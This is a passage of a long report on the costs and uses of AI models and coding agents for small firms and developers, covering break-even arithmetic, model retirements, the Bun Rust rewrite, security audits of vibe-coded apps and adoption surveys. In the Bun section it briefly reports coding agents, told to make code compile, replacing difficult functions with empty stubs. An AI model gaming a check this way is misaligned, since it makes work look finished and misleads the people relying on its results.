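| $2,000 | 292 days | 59 days |

The paper's summary gives a break-even time of under four months at this volume. Compared with GPT-5 nano, only the $500 card breaks even that quickly. At one million tokens a day, the $2,000 card takes 8,772 days, or 24 years. The shop's 400 emails come to about 73,000 tokens a day, so the $2,000 card would take more than 300 years to break even there.

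Even these figures are too favourable to the cards, because Knoop and Holtmann assume that a firm's model writes as many tokens as it reads. A page watcher reads 25 tokens for each one it writes, and providers charge much less for reading. With that mix, GPT-5 nano costs about 6 cents per million tokens instead of 23, and the $2,000 card takes nearly three years to pay for itself at 30 million tokens a day. The formula also leaves out the time spent setting up and maintaining the machine.

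Even on cheap hardware, running a model yourself saves little money at this volume. Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *An Evaluation of LLMs Inference on Popular Single-board Computers*, ran 25 small models on credit-card-sized computers that cost $55 to $130. The $80 Raspberry Pi 5 ran models of up to 1.5 billion parameters at 5 to 15 tokens a second, which is fast enough to label messages. They measured speed and power but not the quality of the answers. Haiku 5.5 would sort the table's 5,000 messages for about 55 cents a month, so the board would take 12 years to pay for itself even if it sorted them just as well. Small firms have better reasons than cost to run a model themselves, mainly that private documents stay in the building and that no provider can withdraw the model.

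### Where these jobs fail

Checking a model's output often takes as long as doing the task by hand. To check whether a message belongs under "complaints", someone has to read it, which is most of the work of sorting it. Such jobs are worth running only if most of the output goes unchecked, so the owner has to know the error rate in advance. If a check of 300 randomly chosen items finds no errors, the true rate is probably below 1%. Checking 300 papers at five minutes each takes 25 hours and costs $500, about five times what CatalystNeuro paid for the model.

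A developer can make the model's answers quicker to check by having it copy out the sentence in which the authors say they used the dataset. Ordinary code can then confirm that the sentence appears in the paper, and a person can judge it in seconds. This doesn't help with the papers the model rejected, because the model gives no sentence for those. Marini, Santos and colleagues report in *Data Gatherer* that their model-based system finds references to datasets with few misses and few false alarms. The job also requires deciding whether the authors reused the data, which is harder.

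Errors on different items also tend to go in the same direction. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 papers reuse data and the model finds them all, but it also wrongly counts 3% of the rest because it mistakes descriptions of a paper's own dataset for reuse. The total would be 1,270, or 27% too high. Reading more papers or asking the same model again won't correct it. A second model may not help much either, since most of the 23 models in the economists' tasks failed on the Sudoku and the grid of zeros. For the zeros, a developer can have the model copy out the digits and let ordinary code count them. For the papers, a developer can check a random sample by hand and use the error rate to correct the total.

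Providers also withdraw models. Anthropic set 20 April 2026 as the retirement date for Claude 3 Haiku, which cost $0.25 per million tokens read and $1.25 per million written. *Claude 3 Haiku*, an entry in a third-party price catalogue, directs the model's users to Haiku 4.5, which cost four times as much. The page watcher's model bill would have risen from $27 to $108 a month, turning a monthly gain of about $56 into a loss of $25. Its owner could have moved to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano for about $22 a month, but would first have had to test whether it did the job as well.

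Firms that have fine-tuned a model, meaning trained it further on their own examples, are more exposed. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service and has closed it to new users. Existing tuned models will work only until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. A firm that relies on one will then have to find a general model that does the job without fine-tuning, or fine-tune an open-weight model, so it should keep its original examples.

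## Software that was not worth writing before

A program that an agent writes keeps working after the provider withdraws the model. Whether it was worth writing depends mostly on how many hours somebody spends building and repairing it.

### A five-minute chore

A chore that takes five minutes a week, such as copying sales figures from a web page into a spreadsheet, costs about $173 a year at $40 an hour. If a programmer needs 20 hours to automate it by hand, the program costs $800 and takes more than four and a half years to pay for itself, and the web page will probably change before then. If an agent writes the program while the owner spends an hour describing the job and checking the result, the program costs $45, including $5 in model fees, and pays for itself in about three months.

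| Chore, minutes a week | Worth a year | Payback, 20-hour build | Payback, one hour and $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $35 | 23 years | 16 months |
| 5 | $173 | 4.6 years | 3 months |
| 15 | $520 | 18 months | 1 month |
| 30 | $1,040 | 9 months | 2 weeks |

To break even within a year, the hand-built program has to save 23 minutes a week and the agent-built one about 80 seconds. Automating most small chores would probably save an amount of time between those two figures.

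The owner's hour makes up $40 of the $45, so a free model would shorten the payback only from 3.1 months to 2.8. If the agent misunderstands the job and the owner spends three hours instead of one, the payback takes nearly nine months. The $173 may also be too high, since few people can do anything useful with five spare minutes a week.

### Failed attempts and repairs

Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, argued in July that agents change more than the effort a successful build takes. He kept hearing from people who had used agents to automate devices in their homes. Makers often don't publish instructions for controlling these devices from another program, so the owner has to work out the commands by studying how the device's own app operates it. Programmers could always do this, but the attempt might fail, and the maker might change the commands a few months later.

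If half of such attempts fail, then by the c/p rule for retries, a working automation of the five-minute chore costs on average $1,600 by hand and $90 with an agent. The handmade version takes more than nine years to pay for itself, and the agent's version takes about six months.

Suppose the maker changes the commands once a year and each repair costs as much as the original build. The hand-built version then costs $800 a year to maintain and saves $173. The agent-built version saves the same amount but costs only $45 to maintain, for a net gain of $128 a year. At that rate of savings, an automation that costs $45 to replace is worth having if it lasts longer than about three months.

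Willison also argues that people mind less about maintaining code, or throwing it away, when it took little effort to make. His evidence is anecdotal, and people whose attempts failed are less likely to talk about them. Repairs also add up. Someone with 20 such automations, each breaking once a year, has to fix one every two or three weeks. The owner may also not notice a break, and a heating schedule that stops working in January could cost far more than the automation ever saved.

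### Whether building software became 90% cheaper

Martin Alderson, who has built software for nearly 20 years, argued in late 2025 that agents had cut the cost of building software by about 90%. His main example is an internal tool for one company. He says a small team used to spend about a month setting up the project, writing the pages where staff view and edit records, and adding tests, and that an agent can now do nearly all of this in a few hours. For one internal tool, he had Claude Code write more than 300 tests in a few hours, a job that would have taken him days.

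He also writes that a month's project now takes a week, which saves only about 75%. This is consistent with the 90% figure if the team shrinks as well. Three people working for a month do about 13 weeks of work, and one person working for a week does 92% less. On this reading, much of the 90% comes from dropping the meetings and handovers between the three.

The saving is limited by the time spent thinking, which Alderson says has stayed roughly the same. If thinking and checking took up a quarter of the original work, coding that took no time could save at most 75%. A 90% saving is possible only if they took up a tenth or less. His example makes that saving easier to reach by assuming that some of the design is already done. It also ends when the tool ships, so it leaves out repairs, hosting and security.

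*Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) raises the last of these. Vibe coding means describing a program in plain language and accepting what the agent writes while reading little or none of the code. The paper treats security faults as a form of technical debt that builds up in fast prototypes, and a scan of seven early products of 500 to 6,000 lines each found weaknesses in several. Alderson agrees that unsupervised vibe coding soon produces a mess. His 90% figure applies to an experienced developer who watches the agent and stops it when it goes wrong, so it is not much evidence of what a beginner would save.

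His conclusion about demand holds even if the figure is too high. He imagines a firm that tracks an important process in a spreadsheet and wants to turn it into an application. At his illustrative prices, an agency would charge $50,000 and one good developer with AI tools would charge $5,000. If the application saved five hours a week at $40 an hour, it would be worth $10,400 a year. The agency's version would take nearly five years to pay for itself, and the developer's would take under six months. At a 75% saving the price would be $12,500, and the application would still pay for itself in 14 months. A lower build cost matters more for custom software than for a product with thousands of customers, because one client has to pay the whole cost.

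### A $5 refactoring

*The Economics of AI Coding*, by Tarek Ziadé (2026), describes how he had Claude split a large project, written in the programming language Rust, into several repositories that January. The work required updating thousands of references between files, rewriting the build scripts and documentation, and running more than 2,300 tests. It took about 3.5 hours over two sessions and, by his figures, cost $4.95 in model fees. He estimated that a human developer would need 16 to 24 hours, at a cost of $800 to $2,400, and calculated a 99% saving in marginal cost.

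The 99% saving leaves out Ziadé's own time, as he says. He guesses he spent about two hours answering questions and reviewing changes. Including that time at his rates of $50 to $100 an hour, the job cost $105 to $205, a saving of 87% to 91%. He also allows that a very experienced developer might have finished in eight hours, which would reduce the saving to about 74%.

The $4.95 is doubtful too. Ziadé asked Claude to analyse the session, and the account lists 45,000 input tokens at $3 per million and 27,000 output tokens at $15, which comes to $0.54. But 72,000 tokens is implausibly low for hours of agent work, since the engineer who logged ten weeks with Claude Code used about 1.3 million per request. At that engineer's average price, $5 buys about 9.6 million tokens, so $4.95 may be closer to the truth than the token count. Either amount is small compared with the cost of two hours of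 a developer's time.

Ziadé's job was a good choice because it was repetitive and the compiler and tests showed when something was wrong. He designed the new structure himself. He warns that many maintenance jobs are messier and that faults could still surface later. He used to skip clean-up work like this because it never seemed worth the days it took.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its founder, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version in Zig, a language that leaves the programmer to manage the computer's memory, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of those mistakes. But in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimated that converting the 535,496 lines of code would take three engineers about a year, during which they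 could fix or add nothing else, and he says the team would never have done it.

The conventional estimate may be low. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that a rewrite planned for nine months can take 18 or more, because other developers keep adding features to the old program and the team has to rebuild those too. A conversion that takes days leaves little time for new features to be added.

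In May 2026 Sumner did it in 11 days with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once. He first spent about three hours with Claude working out how each pattern in the old code should look in the new language, and had it write a guide. He then tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the new version, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth corrected them. The first complete draft did not run. Agents then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and, after that, the failing tests.

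Sumner spent most of those days watching the agents and correcting their instructions. Early on, the agents overwrote each other's work. Later, when he told them to make the code compile, some replaced the troublesome functions with empty ones.

The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. At $100 an hour, three engineers for a year would cost about $600,000. But the comparison favors the agents in some ways. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner works for the company whose model he used, and he had a version that was not yet on sale. Lockwood (2026) points out in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that the $165,000 leaves out the test servers and the work of other Anthropic staff. By late July, agents had 2,475 proposed changes waiting and Bun had not released the new version. Assuming that the work was still costing $10,000 a day, Lockwood arrived at nearly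 $800,000, though he had no figure for the actual spending.

Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, lists the release dates that Sumner announced and missed, starting with 7 July. The stable version came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the port was finished, according to Bun (2026). Some of that time went to other work, since the release also fixed over 2,900 issues and added many features. Claude Code had been running on the Rust version since June. So 11 days is a fair figure for the conversion, but about three months is a better figure for reaching a version the team was willing to call stable.

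GitHub gradually converted the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Stephen Toub, the engineer who led the work, replaced one component at a time while colleagues kept adding features. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the conversion took about 14.5 weeks, $120,000 in tokens and roughly three weeks of Toub's own time. Toub estimates that before agents, it would have taken a whole team a year or two.

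GitHub advertised its rewrite of the Copilot runtime in Rust as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that teammates reviewed the changes and built the parts that connect the new software to other products, and that nobody read all 800,000 lines. GitHub sells Copilot, so it had a reason to simplify the story. Even so, the claim by Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents" is believable, because a team of engineers would have needed a larger budget.

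Few small developers have $120,000, but Bun's port cost only about 31 cents per line of old code. In *Making the migration affordable*, Downie (2026) looks back on moving his open-source blogging program of about 40,000 lines to a newer framework, which he began in 2017. At Bun's rate, the move would cost about $12,300, still too much for most hobby projects. If the price of such work falls five- to tenfold in a year, the move would cost $1,200 to $2,500. Porting a 5,000-line tool at Bun's rate would cost about $1,500 now.

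### Why the tests matter

Sumner could merge a million new lines because Bun already had a large set of automated tests. They were written in TypeScript, so the same tests could check both the Zig version and the Rust one. On Linux they made about 1.4 million separate checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. At 500 lines an hour, a person would need 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, to review a million lines. The tests replaced most of that review time with computing time.

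The tests also made it harder for the agents to cheat. An empty function compiles, but it fails any test that needs it to do something. Sumner checked by hand that the tests were running and that no agent had skipped or deleted any.

Tests can miss bugs that nobody thought to test for. Sumner's team later found and fixed 19 bugs that the port had introduced. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a line that checked a result also performed a necessary step. Rust drops such checks from the finished version of a program, so the step was dropped too, and the bug appeared only in the version users ran.

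Engineer's Codex argues that rewrites suit agents because the old program serves as the specification, whereas the builder of a new product has to decide what it should do. This approach is weakest where users rely on behaviour that nobody wrote down. Downie's blogging program had to keep accepting old web addresses and existing passwords, and an agent with only the source code might not have realised how much readers depended on them.

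Smaller programs can be converted with simpler methods. A developer who writes as threddyrex listed 12 to 15 things his server could do, ordered them by difficulty, and had Copilot rebuild them in Rust one by one. Danjou, who can't write Rust, has converted a command-line tool from Python to Rust in more than 40 steps, one command at a time. An owner with no tests can save the old program's output for a few hundred real inputs, such as last year's invoices for an invoice converter, and compare it with the new program's output.

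In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, the software engineering researcher Arie van Deursen warned against expecting much more than this, calling it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers could modernise several million lines in months. Microsoft had advertised a job with the goal of one engineer converting a million lines in a month. Sumner came close to that goal within weeks, by lines written. But he had created Bun himself and had excellent tests, while the old systems that worry banks and governments often have no tests and no one left who wrote them.

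### Building instead of subscribing

When a custom program takes only a few hours to build, a small firm may question paying every month for a product if it uses only a tenth of it. Suppose the product costs $15 per user a month. With an agent, the firm could build a replacement using ten hours of staff time and $20 of model fees, compared with 100 hours by hand. It expects to use the replacement for two years. Hosting costs $25 a month. Each month, staff spend an hour on repairs and half an hour on updates, backups and removing the accounts of people who have left. Staff time costs $40 an hour.

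| Monthly cost of the firm's own tool | Built by hand | Built with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Build, spread over two years | $167 | $18 |
| Hosting | $25 | $25 |
| Repairs | $40 | $40 |
| Security and backups | $20 | $20 |
| Total | $252 | $103 |
| Users needed to beat $15 each | 17 | 7 |

Even if the build were free, the tool would still cost $85 a month, so a firm with five users should keep paying for its existing software. With ten users, the agent-built tool saves about $570 a year. A 3% yearly chance of a data leak costing $20,000 would cancel that saving, since the expected loss is $600 a year.

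A firm that builds its own software must pay for all the repairs and security, costs that a vendor would spread over all its customers. Building makes more sense when no existing product fits, or when the job is narrow and the price per user is high. Personal software gains most from cheap coding because a tool that one person runs on their own laptop needs no hosting or logins.

Someone who can't program can use an app builder, a website that writes an application from a description and hosts it. DevTools Review's *AI App Builder vs AI Coding Tool (2026)* compares six of them. Lovable, its first choice for beginners, charges $25 a month for 100 credits on its Pro plan. Hosting is included, but the owner depends on the builder as a subscriber depends on a product. Lovable lets users copy their code to GitHub even on the free plan, whereas Base44 requires a $40 plan, so it is worth checking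 whether a plan allows this before starting a project.

At Lovable's example prices, adding a login to an application costs about 1.2 credits, or 30 cents, but the login is also where a mistake can do the most damage.

### Security faults in applications that few people read

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, looked for public GitHub projects in which AI had made the first commit and written at least 90% of the code. They found 9,041, built with Claude Code or Lovable. Nearly all were web applications, and 984 of those (about 11%) were live on the internet. The researchers picked 200 of the live applications at random and had two coding agents audit each one, giving each agent two sets of security instructions.

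The agents produced 11,150 reports, which came to 2,125 possible faults after duplicates were merged. Another agent then tried to confirm each fault, in some cases with a harmless probe of the live application, and two of the researchers reviewed the faults that passed. This left 1,186 faults, about six per application. Of the applications, 91% had at least one fault, and the researchers rated 66% of the faults as critical or high severity. One live application, for a healthcare provider, exposed a large amount of customer information. The most common serious problem was broken access control, where the application lets people see or change things they shouldn't have access to.

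The 91% rate covers people who can program as well as amateurs, because Lovable is aimed at people who can't program but many Claude Code users can. Hand-written applications have security faults too, so without the same audit of a matching set of them, nobody can tell how many of the 1,186 faults are due to AI. The sample also leaves out private code. Still, six faults each is a lot for working applications that strangers could reach.

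The security company RedAccess ran a simpler test of whether anyone could open an application and read its data. It scanned about 380,000 public applications and other items made with Lovable, Base44, Netlify and Replit, and found that about 5,000 (1.3%) contained sensitive corporate information, according to Security Boulevard's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Exposing Corporate, Personal Data* (2026). Futurism's *Open Door Policy* instead reports that 5,000 applications had almost no security and that 40% exposed sensitive data. If the 40% is a share of the 5,000, about 2,000 applications exposed sensitive data. RedAccess has a commercial interest in such findings, but Axios reporters checked some of the cases, including a shipping company's application that showed which vessels were due at which ports.

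Coding agents produce software with fewer reported security problems when the prompt asks for security. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, wrote 100 specifications for web applications and had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex build each of them twice, once with an extra paragraph of security requirements. These included protecting passwords properly and stopping users from reaching each other's data. Automatic scanners reported 35% fewer problems in the applications built with the extra paragraph, and the effect was the same for both tools. The paragraph added a trivial amount of time, raising the median building time from 180 seconds to 350 with Claude Code and from 129 to 168 with Codex.

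The paragraph also roughly doubled the number of outside software packages that the applications relied on. Some applications gained login systems although their specifications didn't include users. Serious faults in the agents' own code fell by nearly half, but the extra packages brought more known vulnerabilities, so the total number of serious findings rose. Scanners raise false alarms, and Andročec did not test whether an attacker could exploit any of the findings. The owner gets a safer program with more parts to keep up to date.

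An audit is affordable too. Deng and colleagues used 2.85 billion tokens to audit 200 applications, or about 14 million each, which would cost around $7 at the average price in the engineer's log. But their agents produced 56 reports per application, and just over half of the distinct faults they reported were real. Someone who can't read code has no good way to tell which ones, and may have to pay a programmer for an hour or two, which costs more than building the application did. They can avoid most of the risk by keeping the program on their own computer and leaving other people's data out of it.

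## Who uses AI coding tools outside large companies

The calculations so far show which projects a small developer could now take on. It is harder to find out how many have done so, because nobody counts small developers as a group. Surveys of programmers mostly reach people who write code for a living. AI companies can study only their own customers, and statistics agencies ask firms whether they use AI at all, not whether they use it to write software. For example, a choir treasurer who built a payments page one evening would probably appear only in an AI company's logs.

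### Surveys of programmers

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has asked about AI tools in its yearly survey since 2023. The share of respondents using them rose from 44% that year to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to its *A look back before we look forward* (2026). The usually quoted 2025 figure of 84% includes 5% who only planned to start. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 51% of professional developers said they used AI tools every day.

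Stack Overflow's 2025 survey ran for under four weeks and drew 49,009 responses from 166 countries, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). Respondents chose to take part, and Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* notes that Stack Overflow advertises the survey mainly on its own website, blog and email list, so frequent visitors are more likely to see it. Programmers who now ask a chatbot visit the site less, so the survey may miss heavy AI users. But nearly a third of respondents skipped the main question on AI use, and if they were the people least interested in AI, the results would overstate its use.

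Stack Overflow's 2026 developer survey received 30,903 responses over seven weeks, and 83% of respondents used at least one AI tool in their work, according to Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026). That is four points higher than in 2025, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Stack Overflow changed the question. Until 2025 it asked about AI in "your development process", but in 2026 it asked about AI "in your role at work" and had people tick the kinds of tool they used. It also stopped asking whether respondents were developers by profession, so Our World in Data has to use responses from people who write code as a primary part of their job instead. The new wording of the AI question suits employees better than hobbyists, who may have no role at work that involves code.

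How often people use AI coding tools has probably changed more than how many people use them. In 2025, 14% of survey respondents used AI agents at work every day. In a separate survey in April 2026, 37% did, according to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026). Among people who use coding assistants or agents, 73% use them daily, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026).

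### Students, freelancers and hobbyists

Students used AI coding tools a little less than professionals did in 2025. Among people learning to code, 40% used AI tools daily and 73% used them at least occasionally, compared with 51% and 81% of professionals. The heaviest users were professionals in their first five years of work, 56% of whom used AI daily. By April 2026, students had nearly caught up with developers in their use of agents, with 38% of students using them daily, compared with 40% of developers and 28% of academic researchers.

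Freelancers are harder to count. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 10.5% of respondents said they were the only person in their organisation, up from 3.9% a year earlier. Stack Overflow suggests that AI agents are making it easier to work alone, but according to its announcement of the results, about the same percentage as before described themselves as freelancers, contractors or self-employed. If freelancing had grown that much, that percentage should have risen too. The increase seems at least as likely to come from a change in who answered, or in how people read the question about organisation size.

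Another 16.8% of respondents worked in organisations with fewer than 20 people, bringing the total for organisations that small to about 27%. The survey's overview combines all respondents' answers on AI, so it doesn't show whether people in one-person businesses use AI more than the 14% of respondents who work for organisations with at least 10,000 employees.

The best evidence on hobbyists is the rise in personal use at weekends. In 2026 Anthropic sampled conversations with Claude every day and sorted them into work, coursework and personal use. In its chat and office-work products, personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Personal use of Claude Code rose similarly, from a lower base. At weekends, Claude Code users did less backend architecture and debugging of connections between programs, and more design of AI agents, automated trading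 and games. Across countries, conversations about starting a business were most common on Saturdays and Sundays.

A study of 128,000 public GitHub projects, cited by Anthropic, found signs of coding agents in an estimated 16% to 23% of them at the end of October 2025. A follow-up found rates more than twice as high among projects created after that. Both studies looked for the tags and settings files that agents leave behind, so they probably undercount agent use. They also include companies' public projects as well as volunteers'.

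### Who was using Claude Code in 2025

In an analysis Anthropic published in April 2025, start-up work made up about 33% of conversations with Claude Code, its coding agent, and enterprise work made up 13%. Students and personal projects accounted for a large share.

These figures are shares of conversations, so a start-up whose three engineers run agents all day counts for far more than a large company where 30 people try the tool once. Claude Code was also only a few months old at the time, and a start-up can adopt a new tool in an afternoon while a bank may spend months approving it. The figures are good evidence that small teams adopted agents first, but they are a poor guide to who uses agents now.

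### How well people outside software do

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers a much larger sample of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model read each transcript and answered a set of questions about it, and the researchers saw only totals over many users.

The model inferred each person's occupation from the project's files, the documents they mentioned and their vocabulary. It was instructed not to treat writing code as a sign of a programming job, so a lawyer who builds a script to find missing clauses in contracts counts as a lawyer. It could assign an occupation in about 70% of sessions. Software and data jobs were the largest group, followed by business and finance, then arts, design and media. Management, sales and legal jobs grew fastest among the rest.

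To measure success, the model first judged whether the person had achieved their goal. Anthropic's strictest measure, verified success, also required hard evidence in the transcript, such as saved code changes that matched the work, passing tests or the user confirming the result was right. The analysis of success left out the 7.7% of sessions without a clear goal.

The model also rated each person's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. The rating concerns the subject of the task, which may be unrelated to programming. An accountant who has never used Python can rate as an expert by specifying exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce.

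| Group | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Software occupations, sessions that produced code | 34% | 89% |
| Other occupations, sessions that produced code | 29% | 88% |
| Novices at the task, all sessions | 15% | 77% |
| Intermediates to experts, all sessions | 28–33% | 91–92% |

Each of the ten largest occupations came within seven points of software workers. Managers did slightly better than software workers, though Anthropic suggests this may be partly because managers more often tell Claude that they got what they asked for.

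Anthropic calculated the expertise figures by comparing sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad type of occupation. Most of the gain from expertise came between the novice and intermediate levels. When a session ran into errors or failed tests, novices reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices gave up on 19% of these sessions without any code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

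By the c/p rule for retries, someone outside software needs about 3.4 sessions for each verified success that produces code, compared with about 2.9 for a software worker. A novice needs about 6.7, roughly twice as many as an intermediate. These counts overstate the cost, because many sessions without hard evidence of success still gave the person something useful. The ratios between groups are more informative, and they suggest that in a small business the person who knows the job should direct the agent, even if a colleague knows more about computers.

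The 29% success rate is for people outside software jobs, a group that includes scientists and financial analysts, many of whom write code regularly. It therefore isn't the success rate of people who can't program. People who install Claude Code without a software job are also likely to be unusually comfortable with computers. The measure may also understate beginners' success, since someone who has never used a system for saving code changes can't produce saved changes as evidence.

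The evidence linking expertise to success is also weakened because the same kind of model rated both from the same transcript. If a session goes badly for reasons unrelated to the user's expertise, Claude will probably correct the user more, and the user will look like a novice. Anthropic's controls don't remove this problem, so some of the gap between 15% and 28% may come from the method. But probably not all of it does, because vague instructions make any job harder to finish.

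Over the seven months, the estimated value of the average session rose 27%. Anthropic estimated what the work would cost on a freelance marketplace, using real job postings for comparison. It calls the estimates coarse and uses them only to compare sessions with one another. The estimated value rose about 43% for sessions that built something new and about 32% for sessions that fixed something. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the combined share for writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%.

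The study does not show whether anyone used the code afterwards. It also excludes sessions in which a program runs Claude Code, such as a nightly automation, and sessions inside other companies' editors. Together, these make up a substantial share of activity.

### Small firms in official statistics

Government surveys use representative samples of firms, and most of these surveys show that small firms are less likely than large ones to use AI. They cover any use of AI, from drafting emails to inspecting parts on a production line, so they show how many small firms have started using it but provide little information about coding.

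The US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six latest rounds up to 4 October 2026. In these rounds, 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees had used AI in the previous two weeks. The rate was steadily lower for smaller firms, down to 21.1% for those with five to nine employees, but rose to 23.3% for those with one to four. The data cover only businesses with employees, so they exclude freelancers who work alone.

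Changes in the Census Bureau's survey wording make trends in AI use hard to follow. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) traces the share of firms using AI from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened its question from AI used to produce goods or services to AI used in any business function, and the rate jumped to about 18%. Since 19 October 2026, because of an executive order, the survey question has referred to "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", which may disrupt the series again.

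In the European Union, 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up 6.5 percentage points in a year, according to official figures in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* (2026) gives the EU's 2024 rates by firm size, and Ireland's Central Statistics Office gives Irish ones for 2025. *Digital and AI adoption among UK SMEs* is one of the few surveys that include one-person firms.

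| Source | Place and date | Small firms | Larger firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willison, from Census data | US, October 2026 | 23.3% (1–4 employees) | 40.7% (250 or more) |
| CSO | Ireland, 2025 | 17.2% | 57.7% |
| Inzonex, from Eurostat data | EU, 2024 | 11% | 41% |
| *Digital and AI adoption among UK SMEs* | UK | 34% (one person) | 68% (50–249 staff) |

Small firms have lower rates of AI use in all four surveys, but a firm counts as a user if anyone in it uses AI, and a large firm has many more people who might. If 5% of workers everywhere used AI and were scattered among firms at random, about 14% of three-person firms and 99% of hundred-person firms would have at least one user. The gap therefore doesn't show that people in small firms use AI less, and they may well use it more per head.

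The type of firm matters too. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms used AI, with higher rates at younger firms. A new software business is probably much more likely to use AI than an old building firm of the same size.

### Using AI, paying for it and relying on it

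These figures vary widely partly because they measure different things. A firm can use free versions of chatbots without paying for AI, or pay for a subscription that hardly anyone uses.

Ramp, which provides corporate cards, tracks the share of its customers that pay AI companies in its Ramp AI Index. By September 2026 more than half did, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Small firms were less likely to pay than medium-sized and large ones, but industry mattered much more than size, and software and publishing had some of the highest rates. The index is above the Census rate for even the largest firms, although it leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software. Ramp's customers must therefore be much keener on AI than American businesses in general, so the index is a better guide to trends than to levels.

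Surveys by companies that sell to small firms need similar care. Worsfold, an economist at the accounting software company Intuit, reports in *Britain's AI ambitions are growing, but are businesses keeping pace?* that around 70% of UK businesses say they use AI regularly. The figure comes from Intuit's own research. *Digital and AI adoption among UK SMEs* reports that only 21% of small and medium-sized firms used AI regularly.

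The British government's figure, 32%, lies between the two. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) describes 3,503 telephone interviews with a representative sample of firms between January and April. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that AI use had doubled from 16% a year earlier. Many of these firms use AI lightly. According to Britain's statistics agency, the ONS, the average firm that uses AI had about 1.6 kinds of AI technology in June 2026, up from 1.4 in September 2023. In the four-country study, more than two thirds of executives used AI regularly, but use averaged only 1.5 hours a week.

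Of the Stack Overflow respondents who used AI daily in 2026, 31% spent four hours or more a day with it. Claude Code runs for an average of 20 hours a week per user, including time when the agent works unattended. In *State of AI 2026*, an open survey of 7,258 web developers, respondents said AI wrote an average of 56% of their code, up from 28% the year before (*The Hype Meets the Data*, 2026). The doubling is more believable than the 56% figure itself, because people who answer a survey about AI are probably keener on it than most, and few of them are likely to have measured the share.

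A developer who can read their code can carry on with another model or by hand, even if AI wrote most of it. An amateur who has never read the code depends more on a particular provider, even if the program is small. None of these surveys measures this dependence.

### What holds people back

Cost is a common complaint. In the 2025 Stack Overflow survey, 53% of respondents agreed that the cost of certain AI agent platforms was a barrier and 15% disagreed. Because the statement was about certain platforms, respondents could agree with it even if cost had never stopped them from using an agent. Small and medium-sized UK firms named cost as a barrier more often than anything else (53%), followed by skills (46%). That question covered digital tools as well as AI, and for a firm with no programmer the cost probably includes staff time and outside help, so subscription fees may be a small part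 of it.

In the same Stack Overflow survey, 87% of respondents were concerned about the accuracy of agents' information and 81% about security and privacy. The most common frustration with AI tools, named by 66%, was answers that were almost right, and 45% said that debugging AI-written code took longer. In YouGov's *Will AI replace traditional software tools for small businesses in the UK*, the main barriers to adopting AI that small businesses named most often were reliability (65%) and data security (51%), while 30% named the cost of switching. These answers are consistent with the calculation for the shop, where review and missed errors cost far more than a cheap model.

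Trust seems to have improved since, but a change in the survey question makes the improvement look larger than it is. In 2025 Stack Overflow asked how far people trusted the accuracy of AI output, and 46% distrusted it while 33% trusted it. In 2026 it offered answers with conditions, and 87% chose one that involved some trust. The largest group, 48%, trusted AI only when they could easily verify the output, and 6.6% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions. A professional can often verify code by running tests or reading it. An amateur may be able to check only whether the program seems to work, which catches a wrong total but not a login page that lets strangers in.

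In the 2025 survey, 28% of all respondents agreed that strict rules from their company's IT or security staff kept them from using AI agents. Small developers largely avoid this barrier because freelancers set their own rules, unless a client's contract specifies them.

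## How much of the extra code becomes products people use

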